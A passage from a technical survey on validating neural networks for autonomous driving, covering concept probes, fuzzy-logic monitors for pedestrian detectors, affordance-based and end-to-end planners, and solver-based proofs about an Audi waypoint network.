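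The experiment includes no rule, retraining or split. Schwalbe and Schels base their suggestion that engineers can enforce concepts without harming performance on other researchers' results. Roychowdhury and colleagues had improved image classifiers by adding logical rules to the loss, and Fuchs and colleagues had trained networks on sub-tasks alongside the main task. Those results make the claim plausible, but they don't show how enforcing a safety rule affects a finished driving network.

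### From digits to body parts

Pedestrian detection was the use case of KI Absicherung, a German research project on safety evidence for AI in cars that partly funded the work described next. Body parts were a hard test for the existing method, Net2Vec. Its average set IoU for parts of objects was below 0.05, a score that a probe can get by marking every pixel. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) changed the loss and other training settings and obtained usable probes for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes on three standard networks. The probes worked considerably better on Mask R-CNN, a large object detector, than on two smaller image classifiers.

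She then used the probes to check whether a network represented the legs of nearby and distant people differently, which could mean it had learned one of the two poorly. A probe trained on people of all sizes showed no size bias beyond that of the score itself, set IoU, which penalises errors on small objects more. The directions for related parts, such as leg and foot, were also more similar than those for unrelated parts.

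### Fuzzy rules on pedestrian detectors

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, used such probes to build a monitor based on the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. They tested it on Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Both output boxes around people but no body parts, so the probes detected eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. If a probe finds an arm where the detector reports no person, the detector has probably missed someone.

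The outputs are confidences between 0 and 1, so the researchers used fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "if–then" to values in between. In one version, the truth of "if $a$ then $b$" is $1 - a + ab$. If a pixel has a confidence of 0.9 for "arm" and 0.2 for "person", the rule is true to degree $1 - 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28$, and the alarm score is $1 - 0.28 = 0.72$. To score a whole image, the monitor averages the alarm scores within 33-by-33-pixel windows and takes the highest average. The researchers counted an image as faulty if at least half the pixels in some window belonged to a person the detector had missed.

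For EfficientDet, the monitor's sensitive setting flagged at least 98% of the faulty images with a precision of at least 0.60, so up to 40% of its alarms were false. Its cautious setting had a precision of at least 0.95 but may have flagged as few as 10% of the faulty images.

Whether 0.60 is good depends on the share of images that were faulty. The study reports 27.7% but doesn't say for which detector. At that share, an alarm that goes off on every image would have a precision of 0.277, a recall of 1, and an F10 score, which combines the two but heavily favors recall, of 0.975. Every version of the monitor on Mask R-CNN also had a best F10 score of 0.975, so the 27.7% very likely refers to that detector, and the monitor was no better than a permanent alarm when recall was the priority. With precision and recall weighted equally (the F1 score), the monitor reached 0.466, compared with 0.434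 for the permanent alarm.

On EfficientDet, the best F10 score was 0.993. An alarm that is always on would score the same if about 58% of the images were faulty. If that share, inferred from rounded scores, is right, 580 of every 1,000 images are faulty. The sensitive setting catches 568 of them but also flags 379 of the 420 good images. The cautious setting catches 58 and raises about 3 false alarms. The sensitive setting supports Schwalbe and colleagues' conclusion that a single rule can uncover a considerable proportion of detection errors, but an alarm that goes off for nine in ten good images would be unusable in a car, so the cautious setting looks more useful.

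They also tried the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to catch false detections of people. Such errors made up 1.60% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's, and the best F1 scores for catching them were only 0.25 and 0.12, respectively. When errors are this rare, false alarms easily outnumber correct ones.

Fuzzy logic helped mainly when the alarm threshold had not been tuned. At the default threshold of 0.5, EfficientDet's F1 score rose from 0.42 with true-or-false logic to 0.59 with the best fuzzy version. When each used its best threshold, true-or-false logic scored 0.749 and fuzzy logic scored 0.755.

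The rule was more convincing as an offline tool. The researchers looked at the images with the lowest rule scores and found that EfficientDet misses people whose faces are only slightly covered, and that Mask R-CNN can draw too small a box when an obstacle divides a person in two. An engineer can respond to either finding by adding training images of that kind, but couldn't tell from a recall figure which images to add.

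The monitor can miss the same people as the person detector because the probe and the detector read the same network. If a pedestrian in dark clothing leaves no trace in the layer, the probe finds no arm and the monitor raises no alarm. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, address this by comparing the detector's internal features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision network and raising an alarm when the angle between them is large. This could reveal people the detector missed entirely, but the angle doesn't identify a broken rule. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) retains the ability to identify broken rules by computing a separate violation score for each rule over a set of predicted concepts.

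### How reliable the probes are

A rule check depends on accurate probes, and the body-part probes were crude. Even at their best thresholds, set IoU ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes on Mask R-CNN and was lower for every part on EfficientDet.

A probe can also change from one training run to the next. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, trained each probe 15 times on three object detectors and three classifiers. Their stability score multiplies how well the probes separate a concept from others by how closely the probes' directions agree. In the first layer they examined in the detector YOLOv5, probes that used every number in the layer's grid scored 0.199. The average cosine between these probes' directions was 0.35, an angle of about 70 degrees, so probes from two runs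 could locate "leg" quite differently. Averaging the layer's output over all image positions before training the probes raised the score to 0.732 and reduced the angle to about 12 degrees, but it discards the concept's location, which a pixel-level monitor needs. The researchers recommend at least 40 to 60 example images per concept, far fewer than a bottleneck requires.

A probe for "animal" may also partly respond to vegetation, because animals rarely stand on roads in photographs. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) pasted objects onto new backgrounds for more than 50 concepts and seven networks. They found frequent background bias, including worse results on road scenes. Training the probe on randomised backgrounds helps to locate the cause. If the bias disappears, it came from the probe's training examples,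 but if it remains, the network itself may represent animals less well on roads, which is more serious.

### Present but not used

Even a perfect probe shows only that a layer contains the information. The 2025 background study gives the extreme example of a network that copies its input. Its output would contain every visible concept, because a person could find it there. Researchers use only linear probes partly because a more powerful probe could compute the concept itself. A linear probe's success is therefore more informative, but it doesn't show that the concept affects the network's decision.

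Consider again the classifier that tells 30 signs from 80 signs by the houses or fields behind them. Suppose one of its layers outputs two numbers, $h_1$ for houses and $h_2$ for the digit 3, and the score for "30" is

$$s = 4h_1 + 0\,h_2.$$

A probe with $w = (0, 1)$ recovers the digit perfectly, but the classifier does not use the digit. The usual test for use is the directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes along $w$. Here it is $4 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0$, which correctly indicates that the digit is not used.

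But if the probe's examples come from the same drives, every 3 appears in front of houses, and training could equally produce $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. This probe also classifies those images perfectly. Its derivative is $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$, so the test wrongly indicates that the classifier relies on the digit. An engineer therefore needs examples that separate the concept from its usual surroundings for the test for use to be informative.

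A tiny change to the image can alter the derivative and even reverse its sign. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the derivative with its average over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image, and they recommend this averaging in early layers, where the problem is greater.

Researchers can also look in the image itself for evidence that a network uses a concept. *C-DFF* (2026), on simulation-based validation of driving perception, assigns each pixel a share of the evidence needed to change the network's output and averages the shares over each concept's area. A pedestrian who covers 50 grid cells with a total share of 20 scores 0.4, while a road surface that covers 1,000 cells with a total share of 30 scores 0.03. The measure needs no probe, but it applies only to concepts with a visible outline.

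### Retraining on broken rules

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), from Schwalbe's present university, Lübeck, tests the enforcement step directly. The method attaches linear probes to a trained network, searches for small input changes that make the network break a rule, and then retrains the network on the altered inputs. Fuzzy logic makes this practical because it expresses the truth of a rule as a number that standard attack algorithms can push towards zero.

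An ordinary attack on a stop sign looks for any small change that makes the network drop the label "stop sign". An attack on the rule "red and octagonal means stop sign" must also keep "red" and "octagonal" active, so it can succeed in no more ways than the ordinary attack. Testing the rule "not octagonal means not a stop sign" exposes a failure that ordinary attacks cannot find, in which the network still labels the sign correctly but no longer detects the octagon.

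Dankworth and colleagues report that retraining on these examples made networks about as robust as conventional retraining on attacks did, and was better at removing semantic biases. They tested several models and datasets, including a code-processing task. This evidence supports enforcement better than Schwalbe and Schels's did, but it compares two kinds of retraining and does not show that a production pedestrian detector would keep its accuracy.

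A successful attack may also have fooled the probe rather than the classifier. The researchers give the example of a change that turns the sign grey while the network still reports "red". Adding "octagonal" to the rule brings back the problem with the German sign data, where the probe may have learned the word "stop" instead of the shape. Retraining would then tie the label "stop sign" more firmly to the lettering, even though the rule appears to be about shape.

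## Planners that output road quantities, lanes and objects before a trajectory

A controller needs measurements as well as yes-or-no concepts to steer and brake. Researchers built driving networks around such measurements, called affordances, a decade ago. Those early systems make the arguments for and against today's more elaborate planners easier to follow.

### Thirteen numbers for a motorway

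Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, named their approach direct perception and placed it between two older ones. One detects every lane, car and sign and assembles them into a model of the scene. The other maps the image straight to a steering angle. Their own network takes a single image from the racing game TORCS and outputs 13 numbers:

- the angle between the car and the road
- for a car inside a lane, four distances to lane markings and three distances to the cars ahead in its own and the neighbouring lanes
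- for a car that is crossing a marking, three distances to markings and two to cars ahead

A short hand-written program drives the car from these numbers. It computes the steering command as

$$\text{steer} = C\left(\alpha - \frac{d}{w}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle, $d$ the distance to the lane centre, $w$ the road width and $C$ a coefficient that depends on the driving conditions. To change lanes, the program measures $d$ from the centre of the new lane instead, and the same formula steers the whole manoeuvre. A second formula lowers the target speed as the gap to the car ahead shrinks.

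The network's errors are in radians and metres, so an engineer can calculate how they affect the driving. On tracks and with cars not used in training, the angle was wrong by an average of 0.033 rad and the distances to the current lane's markings by about 0.16 m. With a width of 4 m, an offset error of 0.16 m changes the bracketed term by 0.04, so the two errors have about the same effect. A guaranteed bound like the 0.03 rad in the lane-keeping example would require knowing the largest errors, but Chen and colleagues report averages.

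The network's estimates of the distance to the car ahead in the same lane were much worse, with an average error of 4.7 m. Chen and colleagues judged them reliable up to 30 m and considered that sufficient because the car never exceeded 72 km/h. That is reasonable if the traffic ahead is moving. But a car braking hard at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 72 km/h, so if it first detects a stationary car at 30 m, it has a quarter of a second to react. This calculation is possible only because the network outputs a distance.

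The affordance system had no collisions in the game. Chen and colleagues also trained a network to steer directly from images. It followed an empty track easily, but in traffic it drove erratically and often hit the cars in front. They give no collision counts, and they trained this network on a little over 80,000 images in traffic, compared with 484,815 images for the affordance network. They trained another affordance network on a similar number, 86,564, and its average error for the car ahead rose to 8.6 m. Driving with this second affordance network would have been the fair comparison, but they report only its estimation errors.

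### Six affordances for city streets

A city has junctions, traffic lights and pedestrians, none of which the 13 numbers cover. Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018), in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, chose a new list for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator:

- hazard stop: whether a car or pedestrian is in a rectangle directly ahead
- red light: whether one applies to the car
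- speed sign: none, 30, 60 or 90 km/h
- distance to the vehicle ahead, up to 50 m
- relative angle $\psi$ between the car and the road
- distance $d$ to the centreline

The last two depend on the route. At a junction, the centreline for a left turn differs from the one for going straight, so the network also receives the navigation command. For steering, the controller computes

$$\delta = \psi + \arctan\left(\frac{k\,d}{v}\right),$$

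where $v$ is the speed and $k$ a constant, and then damps the result to stop the car from swaying. Dividing by $v$ makes the correction gentler at higher speeds. The formula also makes one kind of failure predictable. If the network's estimate of $d$ is always 0.5 m too far to one side, the controller will settle where the estimate is zero, and the car will drive half a metre off centre.

The braking rules are equally easy to read. A hazard stop overrides a red light, which overrides everything else. The controller brakes fully when the network gives a hazard stop a probability above 0.7 or a red light a probability above 0.9. Sauer and colleagues set the hazard threshold lower because they considered missing an obstacle worse than missing a red light.

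A reviewer can find faults in such a design without running it. The hazard rectangle extends 8.2 m ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within that distance only from about 41 km/h or less, yet the list of affordances includes 60 and 90 km/h signs. The distance estimate gives earlier warning of vehicles, but no affordance gives earlier warning of pedestrians. This problem did not show up in the benchmark because Sauer and colleagues limited the car to 20 km/h to match the systems they compared it with.

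Those comparisons were closed-loop. The table gives the share of trips completed in time on the hardest task, navigating a town with cars and pedestrians. The modular pipeline has separately built perception, planning and control modules. The imitation network maps the image and the navigation command to the controls.

| Test conditions | Modular pipeline | Imitation network | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
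| Training town and weather | 77% | 83% | 83% |
| New weather | 89% | 82% | 82% |
| New town | 24% | 38% | 64% |
| New town and new weather | 44% | 42% | 64% |

Affordances made no difference to the success rate in the familiar town compared with imitation, but they helped a great deal in the new town, where the car drove 26.5 km between collisions with pedestrians, compared with 1.9 km for the imitation network. Under the training conditions, it was worse at staying in its lane, entering the opposite lane every 6.7 km, compared with every 33.4 km for the imitation network. The affordances may not account for all of the gains, because Sauer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to their network's use of image sequences and to their tuned controller.

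The imitation network did better on one task, driving straight in the new town, scoring 97% against 93%. Sauer and colleagues traced the difference to one affordance in one weather condition, in which tree shadows on the road disturbed the estimate of $d$ and the car drifted off the street. A steering angle alone would not have shown the cause.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues conditionally proved a steering property of an Audi network that outputs the next waypoint.

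### Outputs that a plan must pass through

Newer planners predict much richer intermediate outputs and are trained as a single network. Most of those discussed here first convert the camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid, a map-like array around the car in which each cell holds a list of numbers with no predefined meaning. Separate parts of the network, called heads, take this grid as input and output lanes, drivable area, objects and their likely movements, or occupancy (which areas will have something in them). Another head outputs the plan.

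The planners differ in how these heads connect. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2022 planner ST-P3 as sequential because it plans from the output of its occupancy prediction. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) introduced UniAD, which links its heads by queries. A query is a list of learned numbers that stands for, say, one vehicle, and a head can work out the vehicle's box from it. According to the UniAD paper, the motion head takes the queries themselves, rather than boxes, along with the bird's-eye-view grid. In PARA-Drive, the heads run in parallel, and the planning head reads only the grid and data about the car itself, such as the navigation command.

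For validation, the important point is whether information can reach the plan without passing through the output that engineers test. Let $h$ be the shared features and $o$ the tested output, for example a list of objects with positions. A planner with a required output computes

$$o = s(h), \qquad \text{plan} = f(o, c),$$

where $c$ contains known inputs such as speed and the navigation command. A planner with a side output computes

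$$o = s(h), \qquad \text{plan} = p(h, c).$$

In the first planner, two images that produce the same $o$ must produce the same plan if $c$ is also the same. Engineers can therefore split the work as in the lane-keeping example and test $f$ on millions of object lists without rendering images. In the second planner, nothing connects the accuracy of $o$ to the plan.

Suppose that 1,000 test images show a stopped car ahead and the object head locates it to within 0.5 m every time. If $f$ brakes for any stopped car located to within 0.5 m, a planner with a required output brakes in all 1,000 cases. A planner with a side output may instead have learned to brake for glowing brake lights. It would then drive into a parked car with its lights off, even though the object head locates the car correctly and still scores 100%.

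The map, motion and occupancy heads in PARA-Drive produce side outputs, so engineers can switch them off after training without changing the plan. Weng and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage, because the planner then runs nearly three times as fast. But since the plan doesn't depend on these outputs, they can't be evidence for how the network arrived at the plan.

As with probes, the features may contain information that does not affect the plan. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) shows a planner running a red light even though its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the grid) is concentrated on the traffic light.

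### Intermediate tasks in open-loop tests

Side outputs may still improve the plan, because training the heads that produce them shapes the features those heads share with the planner. Most of the evidence comes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded real drives. Researchers compare the planned path with the one the human driver took and count how often the planned path would have hit something.

These numbers depend partly on how they were calculated. *ActiveAD* (2024) points out that ST-P3 and VAD, another end-to-end planner, report errors averaged over all times up to the stated second, while UniAD reports the error at that second, which is usually larger. Weng and colleagues found that under UniAD's method even the human drivers' recorded paths "collided" 0.38% of the time, because the method ignored the direction the car was facing and used a coarse grid. They corrected both faults.

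A more basic problem is that most of the recordings show cars going straight. AD-MLP, a planner that has no information about its surroundings and extrapolates from the car's own motion, had a collision rate of 0.20% under the corrected method, compared with 0.40% for UniAD. When Weng and colleagues kept only turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's rate rose to 0.94%, while UniAD's was 0.15%.

They used the corrected method to test planning with only certain information. The first row of the table shows their improved version of UniAD. All figures are averages over a three-second plan, and every version also received the navigation command.

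| Information available to the plan | Collisions | Distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and object queries | 0.13% | 0.53 m |
| Object queries only | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Object boxes only | 0.97% | 1.10 m |
| Map queries only | 0.20% | 0.58 m |
| Map only | 1.22% | 1.59 m |
| Occupancy queries only | 0.38% | 0.78 m |
| Occupancy map only | 1.85% | 3.26 m |
| Nothing else | 5.88% | 4.66 m |

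An engineer can check object boxes, the map and the occupancy map, but planning became much worse when the planner received scene information only through one of them. With boxes alone, the collision rate rose to about seven times the original. Most of the increase came late in the plan, with no collisions at one second and a rate of 3.94% at three seconds. Replacing the boxes with the queries that produce them recovered almost all of the lost performance, so the queries hold useful information that the boxes leave out.

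The test is harsher than a real required interface would be, however, because each version received only one kind of output. The version with boxes, for example, had no map. The table has no result for a planner given the boxes, map and occupancy together, which is the comparison a manufacturer would need.

Weng and colleagues also removed tasks from training. In these experiments, the planner always took the grid as input and never the heads' outputs or queries, so removing a task could affect the plan only through the shared features.

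| Heads trained alongside the plan | Collisions | Off the road | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, motion and occupancy | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| Motion and occupancy | 0.16% | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| Map and motion | 0.64% | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| Map and occupancy | 0.60% | 4.05% | 4.49% |

Removing either motion or occupancy prediction roughly tripled the collision rate. Removing the map did not increase collisions, but the planned trajectory left its lane two and a half times as often, which the usual nuScenes scores do not capture. Motion and occupancy prediction partly duplicate each other. When Weng and colleagues gave the planner access to the object queries, it worked without the occupancy task, with a collision rate of 0.14%.

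One result counts against requiring planners to produce such outputs. UniAD uses its predicted occupancy map to correct the finished plan, moving it away from areas likely to be occupied. Removing this step reduced the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16%. Weng and colleagues explain that the correction is not part of training and produces zigzag paths near groups of objects. The problem may therefore be this particular correction, and a planner trained with the correction in place might do better.

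Two comparisons between complete planners are less conclusive because the planners differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the labels. *GenAD* (2024) credits UniAD's lower collision rate to its additional tracking and occupancy labels. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds for a planner without manual 3D labels, compared with 0.71% for UniAD.

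### Closed-loop results

*DriveTransformer* (2025) objects that PARA-Drive's experiments are all open-loop and so cannot reflect its actual planning ability. UniAD illustrates why this objection is fair. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in closed-loop tests. Holtz and colleagues have since compiled results for Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, and UniAD successfully completes 16.4% of them.

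Holtz and colleagues, most of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, based their planner, BevAD, on PARA-Drive's layout. They kept object detection and dropped the other intermediate tasks, which had not demonstrably improved closed-loop driving in initial tests and slowed training considerably. They give no figures for those tests and did not try removing object detection.

Their comparison of 12 planners on Bench2Drive includes the labels each used in training. Grouped by label, the success rates are:

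| Labels in addition to the expert's driving | Success rates |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Language | 67.3% |
| Objects | 31.2%, 33.1%, 55.3%, 72.7% |
| Objects and language | 54.6% |
| Objects and map | 15.0%, 16.4%, 69.1% |
| Objects, map, image segmentation and depth | 67.3%, 72.3% |

The kinds of label a planner uses explain little of the difference in scores. Planners with the same kinds of label differ by more than 50 percentage points, and the best planner that uses only object labels scores the same as the best one that uses four kinds. BevAD rose from 55.3% to 72.7% when it was trained on more simulated drives, without any additional kind of label.

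It is therefore unclear whether such supervision still helps the strongest planners. Both planners that scored above 70% use object labels, so these results give no reason to drop them, but a planner with only language labels reached 67.3%. For maps and occupancy, initial tests at Mercedes-Benz suggest little or no benefit in closed-loop driving, contrary to Weng and colleagues' open-loop results. On NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark made from real recordings, BevAD scored 86.6 with only object labels, compared with 84.0 for PARA-Drive and 83.4 for UniAD, which also had map and occupancy labels. BevAD also differs in its image network and planning head, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels either.

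Holtz and colleagues hid the outer columns of the bird's-eye-view grid from the planning head and compressed the rest from 6,000 cells to 375. Success rose from 36.4% to 57.4%, but open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 m to 1.43 m, so an open-loop test would not have revealed the improvement. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the full grid had let the planner memorise landmarks from the training drives. Compressing further, to 240 cells, reduced success to 40.9%.

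The compressed cells have no names, so the restriction does not make verification easier. But it shows that giving a planner less information can improve its driving, which weakens the assumption that a narrow interface must make driving worse.

BevAD's output format comes closer to a named feature. Many planners output a list of timed positions, which mixes up where the car goes with how fast. BevAD outputs a path of 30 points one metre apart and a separate series of speeds. The steering and speed controllers act on these directly, so both outputs are required. An engineer can compare the path with the lane boundaries and the speeds with the limit, and tell which was wrong. In a planner that outputs a single best estimate, switching to this format raised the success rate from 51.7% to 57.4% and reduced lane departures and collisions with fixed objects from 0.185 to 0.055 per route. In a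 planner that generates its plan from random noise, the success rate rose from 56.2% to 59.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

These checks all require good labels, too. Holtz and colleagues rejected Bench2Drive's own training data partly because parked cars have no labels in most of its towns. An object head trained and tested on those labels would score well while ignoring parked cars.

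### What developers keep the outputs for

Researchers at companies disagree about how much structure to retain. Weng and colleagues, at the chip maker NVIDIA, claim that their design preserves both interpretability and safety. Its map, motion and occupancy heads can run when needed, or at a lower rate, to explain the scene, check safety or provide a user display. Motzkus, who works at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, and Bernhard are less confident about unified designs. They write in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) that the interfaces that once let engineers test each module have disappeared. Holtz and colleagues dropped most of the heads because of driving performance and training time.

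Some of NVIDIA's three uses are sounder than others. A display of detected lanes and cars shows passengers what the heads output, but passengers may wrongly assume that the car is acting on it. A side output used to explain the plan has the weakness described above.

The case for the safety check is stronger because the check does not depend on how the network produced the plan. A runtime monitor can compare the planned path with the predicted objects and raise an alarm if they overlap. If the vehicle rejects any plan that fails, the object output does constrain the plan, but only as a veto. Engineers can then argue that the car will not follow a path through an object the head has detected, but not that it will brake smoothly or choose a sensible alternative. The argument also doesn't cover objects the head misses, which the planner is likely to miss too because both use the same grid. Similarly,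 a body-part probe can miss the same pedestrian as the detector it monitors. A separate object detector with its own sensors would make a better veto, at additional cost.

### Information that nobody listed

The main objection to a required interface is that it discards any information its designers did not think to include. Weng and colleagues make this point about traditional modular systems, which lose information when each module filters its results before passing them on. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) trains a controller on affordances, but its stated ultimate goal is a version that does not need a hand-chosen list of them.

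In one scene, Sauer and colleagues' system predicts a hazard stop while a pedestrian is still outside the image. The network's attention shifts to the pedestrian's shadow, which is visible at the image's edge. A list of detected pedestrians would be empty at that moment, so a planner restricted to such a list could not react. The affordance "hazard stop" can convey the warning because it describes what the car should do without specifying what the network has seen. Broader quantities can therefore preserve some information that an object list would lose, but they are harder to check. An engineer can measure the distance to a pedestrian with a laser scanner, but has to rely partly on judgement to decide when an early hazard stop is correct.

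The other response is to keep the named quantities and add learned channels for everything else, as the object queries do. The queries recovered nearly all the lost performance in Weng and colleagues' open-loop test, but they have the same drawback as unnamed concepts in a bottleneck. The plan becomes $f(o, z, c)$, where $z$ is the learned part, so perfect boxes no longer guarantee anything about the path.

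Engineers could recover part of the argument by limiting what $z$ can do. Take the invented lane-keeping formula from the beginning and add a learned correction $r$:

$$\delta = 0.1\,y + 0.5\,\theta + r, \qquad |r| \le 0.01 \text{ rad}.$$

With the original tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.02 rad, the steering can now deviate from the formula by up to 0.04 rad, which exceeds the permitted 0.03. Tightening the offset tolerance to 0.1 m restores the bound:

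$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 \text{ rad}.$$

The learned channel thus uses up a third of the error budget, and engineers must measure the offset twice as accurately to compensate. On a straight road, a constant correction moves the car only 0.1 m from the lane centre, where $0.1\,y$ cancels $r$. This gives a parked car slightly more room, but the broken-down lorry that the two named features did not capture would still be in the way. Raising the limit far enough to steer around the lorry would make the bound too loose to be useful.

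## Proving properties of Audi's waypoint network

A hard limit on a learned correction helps only if engineers design the planner around it. Cheng and colleagues, from the supplier DENSO, the research institute fortiss and Audi, tried to prove properties of a network that was not designed this way. The network computes the next waypoint and the car's orientation from camera images. It serves as a hot standby, a backup that runs continuously so it can take over from the main system.

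One requirement was that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Steering far to the left can be written as a simple inequality on the output, but the bend in the road is a condition on what the image shows, and a solver can't use it until someone defines it mathematically.

### Why pixels are the wrong vocabulary

The basic building block for such a solver is a list of linear inequalities. If two images satisfy a list of linear inequalities on their pixels, so does their average. A list that admits two photographs of right bends therefore also admits their average, which shows two faint roads overlaid. Engineers could write a separate list for each kind of picture, but a shadow, a lorry or a small shift within the lane changes thousands of pixels, so they could not write them all. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) similarly argue in *Neuro-Symbolic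 Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could specify stop signs in pixels could use the specification as the detector and would not need machine learning.

Dropping the condition and allowing every combination of pixel values doesn't work either. According to Cheng and colleagues, the solver then always finds counterexamples, such as images without any texture, that experts reject because no camera on a road would record them. Size is another obstacle, since such a network can have millions of neurons.

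### Starting from the late layers

Cheng and colleagues deal with both problems by starting the proof close to the output. People first label images according to whether the road bends right. A small classifier then learns to predict those labels from the values in a late layer. The classifier resembles the probes used for concept embeddings, but it can be a small network itself and must classify every training image correctly.

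The engineers also record the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the layer takes on the training images. A solver then searches these ranges for values that make the classifier output "right bend" and the remaining layers output a forbidden waypoint. If there are none, the network cannot output a forbidden waypoint for any image that the classifier labels "right bend" and whose neuron values lie within the ranges. The proof assumes these ranges, so a runtime monitor in the vehicle checks that the neuron values stay within them.

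The solver can skip the early layers because its analysis covers every value in the ranges, whether or not an image produces it. The guarantee therefore covers real images, subject to the two conditions. Engineers could avoid the monitor by calculating ranges that hold for every possible input, but these ranges are often too wide for the solver to prove anything because they must also cover images of pure noise.

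### The solver's question on three neurons

The following network is invented. Two late-layer neurons have values $n_1$ and $n_2$, and on the training images $n_1$ stays between 0 and 2 and $n_2$ between 0 and 1. A third neuron computes $m = \max(0,\ 2n_2 - n_1)$. The output is the waypoint's sideways position in metres, with positive values to the right:

$$y = n_1 - 3m.$$

The classifier outputs "right bend" when $n_1 - n_2 \ge 0.5$, and "far left" means $y \le -1$. The solver has to find values that satisfy all of these at once:

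$$0 \le n_1 \le 2, \quad 0 \le n_2 \le 1, \quad n_1 - n_2 \ge 0.5, \quad m = \max(0,\ 2n_2 - n_1), \quad n_1 - 3m \le -1.$$

Only the maximum is not linear. A mixed-integer solver replaces it with an extra variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$m \ge 0, \quad m \ge 2n_2 - n_1, \quad m \le 2a, \quad m \le 2n_2 - n_1 + 2(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces $m$ to be 0, and setting $a = 1$ forces $m$ to be $2n_2 - n_1$. The constant 2 is large enough because $2n_2 - n_1$ stays in the interval from −2 to 2 when both neurons are within their ranges.

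If $a = 0$, then $y = n_1$, which is at least 0.5 on a right bend. If $a = 1$, then

$$y = 4n_1 - 6n_2 \ \ge\ 4(n_2 + 0.5) - 6n_2 = 2 - 2n_2 \ \ge\ 0.$$

The waypoint never lies to the left of the car, so "far left" is impossible and the proof succeeds.

Now suppose the forbidden output is "straight ahead", meaning $-0.2 \le y \le 0.2$. The solver finds $n_1 = 1.5$ and $n_2 = 1$, which give $m = 0.5$ and $y = 0$, while the classifier barely outputs "right bend". The solver cannot determine whether a real image produces these values, which would mean the network is wrong, or whether no image does and the ranges are too wide.

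The monitor matters too, because the proof doesn't exclude every forbidden waypoint. An image with $n_1 = 2$ and $n_2 = 1.5$ gives $m = 1$ and $y = -1$, which is a forbidden waypoint on a right bend. The monitor raises a warning for this image because $n_2$ is above its recorded maximum of 1.

Each additional neuron that computes a maximum can double the number of cases, so the solver can handle a few late layers but not the whole network.

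### Results from the A9 motorway

Cheng and colleagues used images taken in varying weather and from different lanes on one segment of the German A9 motorway. They conditionally proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend.

The failed proof matters more for safety. Steering far left on a right bend would be a gross error, but a network that fails to detect the bend would be expected to carry straight on. Cheng and colleagues suspect a limitation of the network. The bend label may also contribute, because on a very gentle bend the correct waypoint is almost straight ahead. A requirement that applied only above a minimum curvature would be fairer.

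Separate ranges for each neuron can allow combinations of values that never occur. If two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, their ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons, which excludes such combinations and still takes little computation to monitor.

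The method leaves the network unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy. Cheng and colleagues do not report solve times or how often the monitor would raise a warning on other roads.

### Traffic that the late layers had dropped

The team also wanted to prove properties about traffic in adjacent lanes, but the classifier for this condition performed close to chance. They explain this with information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network that reduces a large image to a few outputs tends to discard information not needed to compute them. If the late layers don't represent the car in the next lane, no classifier can detect it from those layers.

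This finding is useful in itself because the waypoint can hardly depend on adjacent traffic if the layers that compute it contain no information about that traffic. Cheng and colleagues expect that someone could construct a counterexample by collecting more data or altering images. Training the network to detect adjacent traffic as an additional output would probably keep the information in the late layers, although the waypoint might still not depend on it.

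Xie and colleagues place the classifier outside the network instead. Their "specification network" reads the same image independently, and the solver checks a rule such as "if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network must decelerate". They advise training it on different data, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two networks don't make the same mistakes. The specification network could recognise traffic that the driving network has discarded.

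The drawback is that the solver has to start from the pixels again. Xie and colleagues tested the approach on ten classes of German traffic signs, using images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and classifiers with three hidden layers of 12 neurons. For every class, the solver proved that whenever the specification network detects the sign, the classifier does too. The proofs cover all possible images of that size, but Xie and colleagues suspect that the solver succeeded because the resolution was so low. On handwritten digits, it found counterexamples to the same property in every case except one, where it timed out after half an hour.

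### The bends that the classifier misses

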